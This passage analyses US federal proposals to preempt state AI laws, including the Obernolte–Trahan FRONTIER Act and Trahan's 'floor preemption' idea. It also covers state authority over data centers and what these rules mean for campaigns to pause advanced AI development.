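The leading bill is a compromise between Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In June they released a draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits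 or report incidents. States could still enforce their general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption," which would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. House Bill 40 did the opposite by limiting how strict a Texas city could be. Under Trahan's version, people would argue over which laws count as more protective. A state law that stopped companies from training advanced models doesn't clearly belong to any of the bill's three areas, so whether it survived would probably depend on the final wording and on the courts.

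The administration has left states more freedom over data centers than over AI models. The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) reports that, under Trump's order, its recommendations to Congress should not override state laws on data center infrastructure. On 3 December 2026 he signed a law that speeds up permits for energy projects and power lines. It also limits states' power to block projects over water quality, which New York had used against the Constitution pipeline. But most data centers are on private land, and Liu and colleagues report that developers still need state and local approval.

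For pause campaigns, a state's power to ban buildings is less useful than its power to regulate AI models. A company can avoid a building ban by moving, but a law about the model would still apply when the company serves customers in the state. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, so a federal law canceling the stricter state rules is less likely. Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes to strengthen those rules.
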